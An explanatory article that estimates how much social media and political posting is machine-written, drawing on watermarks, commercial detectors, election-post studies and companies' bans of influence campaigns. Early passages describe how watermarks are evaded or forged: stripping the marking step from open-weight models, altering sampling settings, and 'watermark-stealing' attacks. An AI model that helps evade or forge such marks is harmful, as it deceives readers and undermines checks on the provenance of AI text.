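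A watermark can also appear in text that a person wrote. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers who have Claude clean up or translate their drafts could end up with watermarked releases. Anthropic says that correcting grammar often changes too few words for the watermark to register, but a translation carries the full watermark because Claude chooses every word. If a councillor writes a long post in Spanish and publishes Claude's English translation, the detector may give it the same result as a post that Claude wrote from scratch.

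Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can change the program that picks the tokens and leave out the step that adds the mark. People who run networks of coordinated accounts have the most reason to do this. Customers of a commercial model may also be able to avoid the mark. For six older Claude models, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is.

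Each operator also has its own key, and Anthropic's can't be used to tell whether another company's model wrote a post. A researcher would have to run every post through every company's detector, which would increase the number of false alarms. If ten detectors each independently flagged 1% of human posts, 9.6% of human posts would get at least one flag. Companies that have signed the Code must make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027, for example through a shared service or a public signal in the text that shows which detector to use.

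Outsiders without the key may be unable to tell whether a model is watermarked. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, ran a published test on Claude Fable, which Anthropic states is watermarked. The test asks a model to copy a sentence containing a run of digits and then choose one of four words, such as the names of fruits. If the digits shift the choice consistently, that suggests a watermark. The test found no watermark in any of the ten configurations, although it had detected SynthID-Text on a small model that Desyatirikov had watermarked himself. He showed that this could happen if the watermarking software treats everything in the prompt as text it has already seen, because it then skips the mark at the point the test measures.

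A redesigned test found a large shift in Claude Fable and almost none in two related models that were presumably unmarked at the time. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and its refusals were concentrated on certain digits. This broke a rule Desyatirikov had set in advance, so he classed the result as inconclusive. An unmarked model from another family also showed a shift as large as Fable's. When Anthropic later marked the two related models, one developed a similar shift without any refusals, which makes a watermark the more likely explanation.

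A missing mark is therefore no evidence that a person wrote a post. Anthropic says Claude's own text can lack a detectable mark for several reasons, including short length, heavy editing and an older model. Changes in which models are watermarked also distort trends. Desyatirikov notes that Anthropic's table of watermarked models left out Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on 23 September 2026 but included both by 8 November. A count of marked posts over that autumn would probably have risen even if people had used Claude exactly as before. This marking only began in 2026, so the count could not go back to the release of ChatGPT.

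### A lower bound

A watermark count with gaps can still give a minimum. If a company's detector finds its watermark in 3% of a sample of long posts, and its false-positive rate is 0.01%, then that company's model processed at least about 3% of the sample. If tests show that the detector finds 60% of the company's marked posts of that length, the estimate for that company rises to 5%. Adding other companies' figures would raise the minimum further, as long as researchers count a post only once when two models have processed it.

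This argument is sound, and a minimum with a known false-positive rate would be more dependable than many of the published shares of flagged text. But it would also include AI-assisted text, because a chatbot's translations and heavy edits carry the mark too. And the minimum could be too high if someone forged the mark. Desyatirikov mentions "watermark-stealing" attacks, in which an outsider learns enough about the pattern to imitate it. An attacker could then publish human-written posts that appear to come from a chatbot.

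Researchers may soon be able to try such a count. The Code requires its signatories to give independent researchers, journalists and fact-checkers free, unlimited use of their detectors. Anthropic has opened its detector to such organisations in a private preview. The detector would be most useful for long posts on LinkedIn and Reddit, and least useful for posts on X.

Company records could cover short posts too. The Code allows, but does not require, a provider to log its output so that someone can look up whether a given text came from its system. A lookup could find a 20-word post that has too few tokens for a watermark, although a short slogan could match by coincidence. The Code also limits how long companies may keep the text, and changing a few words would defeat an exact search.

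### What the law requires

If everyone had to put visible labels on text written by language models, researchers could count it without statistical estimates. The table shows who the main laws apply to as of December 2026.

| Law | Who has the duty | Which text | Does it bind an ordinary user who posts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Companies that provide generative AI systems | Generated or manipulated text; under the Code, only above 200 tokens | No, but long text pasted from a chatbot may carry a hidden mark |
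| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | People and organisations that use AI professionally | Text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person reviews it and someone takes editorial responsibility | No |
| China's labelling measures | AI services, platforms and users | All generated text that a user publishes online | Yes |
| California's AI Transparency Act | AI companies, large platforms and device makers | None; the Act concerns images, video and audio | No |

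Both EU duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to add hidden marks, according to the European Commission's page on the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The Code is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show they comply with the Act. About 190 companies and other organisations had signed it by August, Anthropic reports. Article 50(2) also exempts systems that only help with standard editing, so the law does not require a mark on the lightly polished post about the 14 bus, even if it were long enough.

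The most important label for political posts is the visible one required by Article 50(4). It covers text on matters of public interest, which include politics, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*. People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes are exempt, so someone who asks a chatbot for a post about their local bus route need not label it. A party's press office uses AI professionally, but it can publish without a label if a staff member reviews the text and the party takes responsibility for it. Stephenson Harwood adds that the review has to be substantive. Posts from an automated account that publishes political news with no human check would carry a label if its operator obeyed the law.

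Outsiders could not easily check who had used this exemption. *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a summary of the final Code by the law firm Freshfields, explains that publishers must document their review process but need not record each review. The final version dropped an earlier draft's requirement that they also classify text as fully AI-generated or AI-assisted. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are not binding either. The Commission approved the text in July, but the guidelines were to apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages.

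California's law took effect at about the same time as the EU rules. Maxwell (2026), in *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images*, describes it as a requirement to embed data in AI-generated images and audio. On 30 September the state enacted SB 1000, which removed the exemption for AI systems with a million or fewer monthly users (Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*, 2026). The change brings in more companies, but the law still doesn't cover text-only posts. Separate state laws cover deceptive AI material in elections.

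China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since 1 September 2025, go furthest. Services that generate text must add a visible notice to it and put a hidden label in the metadata of any file. Users who publish generated content must declare it and use the platform's labelling tool, so the rule covers ordinary people's posts on any subject. If a user declares nothing but the platform finds signs of machine generation, the platform labels the post as suspected AI content. A count of Chinese labels would therefore mix users' declarations with platforms' guesses, and the guesses would include false positives and miss some generated posts, as ordinary detectors do.

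## How much of social media as a whole is machine-written?

The most recent figures for social media as a whole come from the detector companies GPTZero and Pangram. Each offers a browser extension that labels posts as human-written, machine-written or mixed as a user scrolls past them. *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) reports that GPTZero's extension flagged 18% of the posts its users saw on five large platforms from July to October 2026. Spero reported 13.8% for Pangram's extension in July. Both figures are lower than the share of web pages that contain AI-generated or AI-edited text, which *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* puts at roughly one in four.

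| | GPTZero | Pangram |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | July to October 2026, from scans that began on 23 February | 24 April to early July 2026 |
| Whole collection | 43 million distinct posts on nine platforms | 1,002,627 distinct posts on five platforms |
| Minimum length | Under 300 characters, but the extension skips the shortest posts | More than 50 words, or about 300 characters |
| What the share counts | Posts with the label "AI" (another 3% got "mixed") | Fully AI-generated posts |
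| All posts | 18% | 13.8% |
| Longer posts | 38% of those with 1,000 to 2,000 characters | 25.7% of those over 250 words |
| LinkedIn | 42% | about 26%; more than 40% over 250 words |
| Facebook | 25% | not covered |
| X | 13% | 10.0% |
| Reddit | about 5% | 4.4% |
| YouTube | about 5% | not covered |

The 26% for LinkedIn is a calculation from Spero's statement that LinkedIn supplied a third of the posts and 62% of the flagged ones.

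The share of posts flagged as machine-written varies widely with length. GPTZero flagged 5% of posts under 300 characters, 28% of those with 600 to 1,000 characters and 38% of those with 1,000 to 2,000, but only 26% of those over 5,000, according to a Russian news report by Antipov (2026), *Интернет мёртв, но продолжает писать посты*. People rarely bother to generate a one-line reply, and chatbots tend to write at length. Detectors also miss more machine text in short posts, so some of the difference may be measurement error.

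On Reddit, Pangram's detector flagged 11.6% of the posts that start a discussion as machine-written, while it classed 98.1% of replies as human. Length does not fully explain the difference, because when Spero compared texts of similar length, the opening posts were still about five times as likely to be machine-written. Replies made up 72% of the Reddit items, which is why the overall figure was only 4.4%.

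### Whose feeds the extensions scan

Both companies' data come from posts that platforms showed to people who had installed a detector, which is not a random sample of posts or of people. Pangram's data cover only users who agreed to share their results. According to GPTZero, its extension works only for logged-in users, and the free plan stops at 100 scans an hour, so paying customers who scroll a lot may be overrepresented. Collecting more posts doesn't make the sample more representative. If 42% of the LinkedIn posts in extension users' feeds are machine-written, compared with 20% in everyone else's, ten times as many scans would still give 42%.

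In 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*, Spero argues that the Pangram figures are a lower bound, because people who install a detector are more likely to block or mute accounts that post machine-written text. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Writes Almost Half of LinkedIn Posts Despite Slop Crackdown* (2026) describes a software engineer who no longer opens posts that a detector flags. If LinkedIn responds by showing him fewer of them, his feed will contain less machine text than his colleagues' feeds. But the Pangram figures could also be too high, since people who see a lot of machine text have more reason to install a detector. LinkedIn also supplied a third of Pangram's posts, surely far more than its share of all social media posts.

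Both companies benefit from concern about machine text. Around the middle of 2026, GPTZero's website showed a running total of flagged posts beside a countdown to the day when the internet would be "100% AI", then about five and a half years away. The countdown depended on continued growth, but GPTZero's overall figure stayed at 18% to 19% from July to October. Pangram has a partnership with Substack, one of the platforms it measured, according to Columbia Journalism Review. These interests give both companies a reason to publicise their highest figures, but they do not make the figures wrong, and independent tests found both detectors accurate on longer passages.

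### Do the two companies agree?

The similar LinkedIn figures in the headlines, just over 40% from Pangram and 42% from GPTZero, cover different sets of posts. Pangram's figure covers only posts of more than 250 words, while GPTZero's covers nearly all lengths. Pangram's share for all LinkedIn posts over 50 words is about 26%.

GPTZero's running total is closer in time to Pangram's figure. At 2.98 million texts, GPTZero had flagged 14.4%, close to Pangram's 13.8%. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero flagged 392 of the AI articles (78.4%) and 10 of the human ones (2%). If the detectors treat social media posts the same way, Pangram's share for a single platform predicts GPTZero's. For X, where Pangram's share is 10%, the predicted GPTZero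 share is 10% × 78.4% + 90% × 2%, or 9.6%.

| Platform | Pangram | GPTZero, predicted from Pangram | GPTZero, running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 4.4% | 5.4% | 4.8% |
| X | 10.0% | 9.6% | 9.0% |
| LinkedIn | about 26% | about 22% | 39.5% |

The predictions are close for Reddit and X. Part of this agreement may be luck, because GPTZero also counts posts of fewer than 50 words, which it rarely flags. Without those posts, its shares would probably be higher than Pangram's.

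For LinkedIn, the prediction is far too low. GPTZero should have flagged fewer posts than Pangram but flagged many more, and the short posts in its sample make the gap harder to explain. *Synthetic Sources?*, a 2026 study, gives no reason to think that GPTZero generally flags more text than Pangram. Of 105 articles from sites known for machine-written content, Pangram flagged 72 and GPTZero flagged 73. Comments can't account for the gap either. Spero found that a LinkedIn post was 1.35 times as likely to be machine-written as a comment, so even if GPTZero had scanned only posts, Pangram's figure for posts alone could be at most about 35%.

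The two groups of users may follow different people. The companies may also separate AI text from AI-assisted text differently. GPTZero's *We're Launching AI Vision to Catch AI-Generated Content Across Social Platforms* lists an "AI Polished" label, which is not one of the three labels in Cui's report. If polished posts now count as AI, this would raise the LinkedIn figure in particular, because LinkedIn had writing tools built into its site for years.

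A third company, Originality.ai, got a result about twice as high. It classified 81.2% of 5,000 public LinkedIn posts from July 2026 as likely AI, according to AdNews' *More than four in five LinkedIn posts now likely AI-generated* (2026). The posts had at least 100 words and covered nine topics. If the true share were 42%, the detector would have had to flag about two thirds of the human posts to reach 81%. In the independent tests described earlier, it wrongly flagged between 0.1% and 3.8% of human passages, so the sample or the treatment of polished text is a likelier explanation for the higher figure than false alarms. The three companies' estimates of the machine-written share of LinkedIn posts range from a quarter to four fifths.

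Independent evidence for the low Reddit figure is weak. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* found that posts and comments from 2024 and 2025 got almost the same detector scores as those from 2021 and 2022. This is consistent with a machine-written share of a few percent, which would hardly change the scores. But the study's main detector, Fast-DetectGPT, missed most comments written by modern models, so the share could also be larger.

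### Growth since 2022

*More than 40% of LinkedIn posts flagged as AI-generated* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that GPTZero flagged an average of 10% of content as AI-generated on LinkedIn, X and Reddit in February, and 19% on those three plus Facebook and YouTube in July. GPTZero attributes the levelling-off since then to the platforms' measures against AI content.

Some of the rise may come from the change in what the extension scanned. Suppose that 20% of the scanned posts come from LinkedIn and 40% each from X and Reddit. With GPTZero's latest shares for these platforms, the overall figure is 15.6%. If the mix shifts to 40% LinkedIn and 30% each for X and Reddit, the figure rises to 22.2%, even though the share on each platform stays the same. Deccan Chronicle reports that GPTZero's flagged share on LinkedIn rose from about 30% in March to 42% in July. This is better evidence of growth because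 it covers a single platform, though new users with different feeds could have contributed to the rise.

For earlier years, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, offer a baseline that does not depend on volunteers' feeds. They collected 1.17 million articles from the blogging site Medium, 245,000 answers from the question-and-answer site Quora and 982,000 comments from Reddit. The texts date from January 2022 to October 2024, or to July 2024 for Reddit. They left out texts under 150 characters. After comparing 14 detectors, they chose a trained classifier that classified 97.9% of their test texts correctly. Its human-written training examples included pre-2022 posts from the same three sites.

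| Site | Flagged share, January 2022 | Highest monthly share | Last months of the data | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 1.77% | 37.03% (October 2024) | 37.03% | 1.82% |
| Quora | 2.06% | 38.95% (August 2023) | about 20% | 1.36% |
| Reddit | 1.31% | 2.95% | 2.45% | 1.70% |

The paper's abstract reports that the machine-written share of Quora rose from 2.06% to 38.95%, but the second number is the peak, and the share had fallen by about half a year later.

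The study is good evidence of when machine text arrived because it uses one detector for the whole period, and the months before ChatGPT serve as a control. On Medium, the flagged share stayed close to the false-positive rate until November 2022, then jumped to 10.2% in December and reached 30.2% by the following July. On Quora, it rose from 2.9% to 15.1% in a single month, which is faster than human writing changes.

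On Reddit, most of the flags are probably false alarms. Correcting the flagged share of 2.45% for detector errors, with a true-positive rate of 98% and a false-positive rate of 1.70%, gives a machine-written share of (2.45 − 1.70)/(98 − 1.70), or 0.8%. This estimate is uncertain because the flagged share before ChatGPT was only about 1.3%, so the false-positive rate on Reddit may be lower than the measured 1.70%. Using 1.3% as the false-positive rate gives 1.2%.

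The study is less informative about how much of the text was fully machine-written, because Sun and colleagues trained the classifier to also flag human posts that a model had only polished. The cause of Quora's decline is also unclear. They suggest that users lost interest in Poe, the chatbot service that Quora launched in 2023, but they did not test this. The classifier may also have missed more machine-written text as people moved to newer models, though it was right at least 92.5% of the time on nine models that were not in its training data.

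The 2024 figures and the 2026 scans also do not form a single series. On Medium, Sun and colleagues flagged 37% of articles in October 2024. GPTZero's running total for Medium was 22.3% in mid-2026, and its December report gives 33%. These figures probably differ because Sun and colleagues counted polished articles and collected texts directly from the site, while GPTZero counted what its users happened to see. That is more plausible than machine text falling by two fifths and then mostly recovering. Reddit comments are easier to compare. Sun and colleagues flagged 2.45% of them in July 2024, and Pangram classed 1.9% of replies as something other than human in 2026. These figures show no sign of growth, although the two detectors have different error rates.

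Readers may also see less machine text than its share of articles suggests. In a balanced sample of 16,600 Medium articles, those flagged as machine-written averaged 69 likes and the others 128. The gap remained when Sun and colleagues compared authors with similar numbers of followers. Extension data come closer to what people see, but both companies count each post only once, even if users scan it repeatedly. GPTZero's users ran nearly 69 million scans on 43 million posts.

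### What the figures imply for politics

If political posts follow the general pattern, machine-written text should be more common in candidates' long LinkedIn posts than in voters' replies on Reddit. Facebook's 25% would also be relevant to political posts, because Zaman and colleagues found that most political posts there come from pages that are not mainly about politics.

Applying these rates to political posts would still be guesswork. If nearly all the posts in a political discussion on X have fewer than 300 characters, GPTZero's rate for X would give an estimate of 13% machine-written, while its rate for short posts would give 5%. Pangram's data leave out nearly all posts that short.

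The machine-written share also varies by subject. Sun and colleagues found the highest shares on Medium in articles about technology and software development. Figures for whole platforms mix politics with job advice, recipes and product launches. LinkedIn's figure may be an especially poor guide to political argument, since people write there to impress employers and customers. The share also differs between forums on the same site, and La Cava and colleagues found that it stayed below 1.3% in r/politics through 2024.

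Neither scan covers TikTok, Instagram or Telegram, where people also discuss politics. On the platforms the scans do cover, GPTZero's detector would probably miss covert campaigns whose operators fine-tuned a model on social media posts, as the Canadian study suggests.

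## How much political discussion by the public is machine-written?

In most samples of political posts by the public, all from 2024 or earlier, researchers have flagged between 0.4% and 3% as machine-written. English-language research seems to contain no estimate for 2025 or 2026, including for the US midterm elections of November 2026. When the share is this low, many of the flagged posts could be false alarms, but detectors also miss a good deal of machine-written text.

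### Election posts on X

The largest sample is 24.7 million posts on X about the 2024 US presidential election. Chen and colleagues flagged 1.37% of them as machine-written, using a RoBERTa classifier they trained themselves. Its human examples were 12,000 posts about the 2020 election, written before ChatGPT existed. They produced the machine examples by showing human posts to four language models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and asking for new posts on the same topics in the style of Twitter users.

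They tested the classifier on 6,000 other posts, half of them human, and reported an F1 score of 0.96 but no false-positive rate. The F1 score combines the true-positive rate with precision, the fraction of flagged texts that really are machine-written. When half of the test texts are human, it depends on the true-positive rate $T$ and the false-positive rate $F$ as follows:

$$F_1=\frac{2T}{1+T+F}$$

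A score of 0.96 is compatible with any false-positive rate from 0% to 8.3%, but the election posts narrow this range. The detector flagged 1.37% of them. If a detector flags machine text more often than human text, the share it flags in any sample is at least its false-positive rate, so that rate was at most 1.37% on these posts. The corrected share of machine text is about 1.5% if the false-positive rate was 0%, 0.9% if it was 0.5%, 0.4% if it was 1%, and zero if it was 1.37%.

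These figures assume that the classifier caught about 93% of machine-written posts, as the F1 score implies. It probably caught fewer, because the test posts came from the same four models and the same prompt as the training posts. The Canadian study of fine-tuned models found that classifiers trained on standard models did little better than guessing on posts from fine-tuned ones. If Chen and colleagues' classifier caught only half of the machine text and raised no false alarms, the share would be 2.7%. But it may have mistaken some long human posts for machine text, because X now lets paying subscribers write longer posts than anyone could in 2020, so the classifier had no human examples of that length.

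The 1.37% figure for text comes from the first version of the paper, dated February 2025. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025) revised it in May under the title *Synthetic Politics*. The new title and abstract cover only images, about 12% of which the team classed as AI-generated. The abstract gives no share for text and does not explain the change. The researchers may have narrowed their subject, but the 1.37% is weaker evidence now that they no longer present it as a main result.

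Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Speculation*, ran different detectors on the same public collection of election posts. They trained two classifiers on different sets of multilingual examples and flagged a post only if one classifier gave a probability of 1.0 that it was machine-written and the other gave a probability above zero. They sampled up to 10,000 posts per month and flagged 0.9% overall as machine-written. The flagged share rose from 0.44% in January 2024 to 2.39% in November. (They date the collection from May in one place but report monthly shares from January in another.)

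In a test on social media texts in 22 languages, this strict rule caught 49.9% of machine-written texts and flagged 1.08% of human ones. Its false-positive rate must have been lower on the election posts, because it flagged only 0.44% of the January posts. Correcting for missed texts and for a false-positive rate between 0% and 0.44% gives a share of 0% to 0.9% for January and 3.9% to 4.8% for November. The November figure is the highest for political posts on X in either study.

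The rise is too large to be chance, since the November sample contained more than 200 flagged posts and the January sample about 40. But the correction assumes that the false-positive rate stayed the same all year. The November posts cover only the first six days of the month, when X was full of appeals to vote, results and victory messages. If the detectors flag such posts more often, part of the rise is false. Chen and colleagues stopped at the end of September, before this period. They described the daily share of machine text as stable, with an average of 1.06%. The share for the whole sample was 1.37%, so the daily share must have been higher on busy days, which fits badly with their description.

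### Long comments on Reddit

La Cava and colleagues provide the best evidence for Reddit. In r/politics, the share of comments of at least 250 tokens that Fast-DetectGPT scored at 0.99 or above peaked at 1.28% in September 2023. Their discussion category, which also included r/PoliticalDiscussion, r/changemyview, r/unpopularopinion and r/SeriousConversation, contained about 1.45 million long comments and had the lowest peak of their five categories. The highest monthly shares elsewhere were 8.46% in r/teenagers and 7.69% in r/malefashionadvice.

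La Cava and colleagues suggest that people come to political forums to express their own views and have little reason to let a model write for them. This is plausible and would also explain why the machine-written share was higher among posts that open a discussion, which take more work than replies. In r/changemyview, where users invite others to argue against an opinion, the machine-written share of opening posts reached 3.45% in the third quarter of 2024.

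Some of the flags must be false alarms, though. The highest share for opening posts in any forum was 7.53%, in r/socialism in the last quarter of 2022. ChatGPT came out on 30 November, so most people had no access to a chatbot for the first two thirds of that quarter. The detector also flagged r/teenagers posts written before ChatGPT's release. La Cava and colleagues found that those posts were repetitive and lacked punctuation, which they attributed to earlier text generators, but teenagers also write that way themselves. The study gives no false-positive rate for Reddit, so we don't know how much of the 1.28% in r/politics would remain after a correction.

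The flagged comments may have had an influence disproportionate to their number. In August and October 2024, flagged comments in r/politics got significantly higher scores (upvotes minus downvotes) than unflagged ones. The study reports an effect size of 0.30 for those months, which means that a randomly chosen flagged comment was 30 percentage points more likely to score higher than a randomly chosen unflagged one than to score lower. But flagged comments in the discussion forums averaged 419 words and unflagged ones 253, and the study did not match comments by length, topic or the author's popularity, any of which could explain the difference.

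*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) treats 30% of comments on political Reddit as machine-assisted. This much higher figure is not an estimate, because the researchers gave that label to the 30% of comments that a detector scored as least human.

### Fact-checked posts and other languages

Most of the evidence about languages other than English comes from Macko and colleagues, who also ran their detectors on posts containing claims that professional fact-checkers had examined. They had about 25,000 such texts for each year from 2021 to 2023. The detectors flagged 0.93% of the texts as machine-written in 2021, 1.85% in 2023 and 2.15% in 2024, for which the data end in March.

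Macko and colleagues conclude that language models wrote or modified at least 1.7% of the 2023 texts. They get this by multiplying the flagged share by 0.93, the lowest precision in their tests. But precision depends on how much machine text a sample contains, and their test collections were 50% to 89% machine-written. In a sample with 2% machine text, a detector with the error rates from their social media test would correctly flag 1.0% of all posts and wrongly flag 1.06%, for a precision of about 49%.

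Their conclusion is still roughly right, because the detectors' misses offset the false alarms. If all of the 2021 flags were false alarms, the false-positive rate was 0.93%. Correcting for that and for a true-positive rate of 49.9% gives a share of 1.9% for 2023 and 2.5% for early 2024. Macko and colleagues mention that some of the 2021 flags might be posts that people had put through translation software. Subtracting those posts still makes sense, because chatbots didn't write them.

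The differences between languages are harder to interpret. Polish had the highest flagged share, at 4.7%, followed by French at 4.2%. Macko and colleagues ignored one classifier's confident flags in Arabic, German, Italian and Russian, where its false-positive rate had been above 10% in tests. Its flags would still have counted in a language where that rate was 5%, so the Polish and French figures could be largely false positives.

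The same problem affects their results for Facebook posts about the war in Gaza from October 2023 to January 2024. They flagged 3.16% of these posts, including more than 10% of the French ones, around 4.7% of the English ones, and less than 0.5% of those in Hebrew, Hindi and Arabic. The Arabic share is low partly because, under their rule, only one classifier could trigger a flag in that language. French speakers may have used language models more often than Hebrew speakers, but a comparison would need false-positive rates for each language, measured on similar posts from before ChatGPT.

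Political falsehoods do not seem to be machine-written much more often than other political text. Among the fact-checked posts, Macko and colleagues flagged 1.36% of those rated false and 0.76% of those rated true as machine-written. Only 786 posts were rated true, so the second figure is six posts. The researchers say their results do not indicate significantly heavier use of models for disinformation than for legitimate purposes.

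The table brings together the flagged shares and, where the error rates allow it, a corrected range.

| Study | Posts | Detector and cutoff | Flagged share | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 24.7 million election posts on X, July to September 2024 | RoBERTa classifier trained on election posts | 1.37% | 0–1.5% |
| Macko and colleagues | Up to 10,000 election posts on X per month, 2024 | Two classifiers, one of them certain | 0.44% in January, 2.39% in November | 0–0.9% in January, 3.9–4.8% in November |
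| La Cava and colleagues | r/politics comments of 250 tokens or more, 2022 to 2024 | Fast-DetectGPT, at least 0.99 | At most 1.28% in any month | Not possible without a false-positive rate |
| Macko and colleagues | Fact-checked posts in many languages, 2023 and early 2024 | Two classifiers, one of them certain | 1.85% in 2023, 2.15% in 2024 | 1.9% in 2023, 2.5% in 2024 |
| Macko and colleagues | Facebook posts on the Gaza war in five languages, October 2023 to January 2024 | Two classifiers, one of them certain | 3.16% | Not possible without false-positive rates by language |

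The corrected ranges account only for uncertainty about false alarms. They all assume that the detectors caught machine text on the platforms as often as they did in tests.

### How concentrated is it?

Chen and colleagues report that about 3% of "text sharers" were responsible for 80% of the machine text. These "text sharers" cannot be the 170,980 accounts with at least one flagged post. The classifier flagged 1.37% of 24.7 million posts, or about 339,000. If 3% of those accounts, about 5,000, had shared 80% of the flagged posts, the other 166,000 accounts would have shared only 68,000 between them, but each had at least one.

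The 3% must therefore refer to all 3.1 million accounts in the sample. At least 103,000 accounts, or 3.3% of all accounts and 60% of those with any flagged post, produced 80% of the flagged posts. These 103,000 accounts averaged about 2.6 flagged posts each over three months. Machine text on X was much less concentrated than fake news on Twitter in 2016, when 0.1% of users shared nearly 80% of it.

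False alarms could also produce a pattern like this. An account with 1,000 posts gets more false alarms than an account with three, and a person whose style resembles a chatbot's will trigger the detector repeatedly. Most accounts would still have no flags, because there are fewer false alarms than accounts.

The same caution applies to La Cava and colleagues' finding that about 2% of active users posted all the machine-written comments in their Reddit sample. When a detector flags about one comment in a hundred, most users can't have any flagged comments. The share of these users' own comments that was flagged is more informative. It ranged between 10% and 40% and was around 20% after the first wave of adoption. If the detector was right, these people wrote most of their comments themselves and used a model for the rest, which looks more like a habit than an automated campaign.

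To find the accounts with the widest reach, Chen and colleagues used an h-index to rank the 17,584 accounts that had posted at least five times and had been retweeted. An account has an h-index of at least 10 if ten of its flagged posts each got at least ten retweets. The researchers called the top 1% (175 accounts) "superspreaders". X had suspended ten of them. Of the rest, 77 leaned right, 74 leaned left and 14 had no clear affiliation. The abstract describes superspreaders as more likely to lean right, but that finding comes from the accounts that spread AI-generated images, of which 64 leaned right and 24 left.

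For most accounts that shared machine text, flagged posts made up less than a fifth of their posts, although the fraction was higher among superspreaders.

### Coordinated accounts

Researchers can also look for machine text by finding suspicious accounts first and then testing their posts. Cinus, Luceri and Minici (2024) did this in *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* with 6.0 million X posts, 4.3 million Telegram messages and 46,310 Facebook posts from May and June 2024, all about the US election.

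They looked for two kinds of coordination, accounts promoting the same links and accounts posting nearly identical text on the same day. For links, they gave more weight to those that few others shared. In each case they drew a network connecting similar accounts and kept only the groups with the strongest connections. They found 764 coordinated accounts on X, 233 channels on Telegram and 25 pages on Facebook, between 0.4% and 1.5% of the accounts on each platform.

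On Telegram, the coordinated channels relied on machine-written text significantly more than the others. On Facebook the pattern was reversed, and on X the two groups were about equal. Cinus and colleagues plot the shares without giving numbers and describe them as limited.

The detector was too error-prone for the shares to mean much. The paper reports its precision and true-positive rate on test sets of 500 human and 500 machine texts per platform, and the false-positive rate can be calculated from these figures.

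| Platform | Precision | True-positive rate | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 87.2% | 66.9% | 9.8% |
| X | 89.4% | 56.1% | 6.7% |
| Telegram | 96.0% | 59.6% | 2.5% |

If 2% of the posts on X were machine-written, only one in seven of the posts flagged by a detector with these error rates would actually be. Cinus and colleagues found the most machine text on Facebook, where the false-positive rate was also the highest, so the detector's mistakes could explain the ranking of the platforms. The difference between groups on Telegram is better evidence, since the detector made fewer mistakes there. But coordinated channels on Telegram posted a lot about vaccines and alternative medicine, and false-positive rates can vary with the subject, as Dutta and colleagues found with comments on CNN videos.

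Some of the accounts were not covert. All 16 Facebook accounts that the text comparison found belonged to The Young Turks, a left-leaning news network whose pages share material openly.

The search probably missed most coordinated accounts. When tested on 26 known influence campaigns, the method found only about 10% of the accounts involved, though more than 90% of the accounts it flagged were correct. To count as coordinated by their text, two accounts had to post nearly the same thing, with a similarity of at least 0.95 out of 1. A campaign that uses a language model can word the same argument differently in each post, which makes it harder to find than one that copies and pastes.

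Grimme (2026), in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, looks for clusters among the messages that a detector flags as machine-written. He had OpenAI's GPT write messages, mixed them into real message streams, and compared several detectors, of which a RoBERTa classifier did best. Grouping the flagged messages by time, user and topic recovered the artificial campaigns he had planted. With the same method, he found increasing amounts of machine text and coordinated activity in real data from the 2024 US election.

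A made-up case shows why grouping posts by hour helps. A topic attracts 10,000 posts a day, or about 417 an hour, and a detector wrongly flags 1% of human posts, so it raises about four false alarms an hour. One afternoon, a campaign publishes 60 machine-written posts on the topic within an hour, and the detector catches 48. The flags for that hour jump from about four to 52. Over the whole month, the campaign's posts make up 0.02% of all posts on the topic. The detector raises about 3,000 false alarms in that time, a total that varies by about 55 either way through chance, so the extra 48 flags would not stand out.

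Clusters can also have innocent causes. If a detector wrongly flags a popular slogan, it will flag every copy, and hundreds of supporters may copy the slogan within an hour of a debate. An analyst would need to read the posts in a cluster before calling it a campaign. Operators can avoid forming clusters by spreading their posts over days and topics.

### What companies see in their own logs

Companies that run language models can see who asked for a text and what for, so they don't need a detector. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian (The Record, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). Both campaigns combined ChatGPT with older methods.

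According to OpenAI, the Russian campaign used a research centre in Latin America as a front, and the centre's local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for. The operators used ChatGPT to forge documents, which they passed off as leaks. Some of the resulting claims spread so widely that officials had to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed or republished nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets. They also posted comments written by ChatGPT on social media, but these seem to have attracted little attention.

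Neither campaign would noticeably change an estimate of the machine-written share. A hundred articles are a tiny fraction of the 24.7 million posts that Chen and colleagues collected, and 10,000 comments would add only 0.04 percentage points. The Russian forgeries, which had the most effect, might not have added any machine-written posts, because people who argue about a forged document usually write their own posts.

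A campaign could raise the share. Adding one percentage point to Chen and colleagues' sample would have taken about 250,000 posts over three months, or 2,700 a day. Software could easily post that much from 250 accounts, at eleven posts a day each, though X might suspend many of them. The low shares from 2024 therefore suggest that few operators were posting at that scale in English-language election debate, or that detectors missed their posts.

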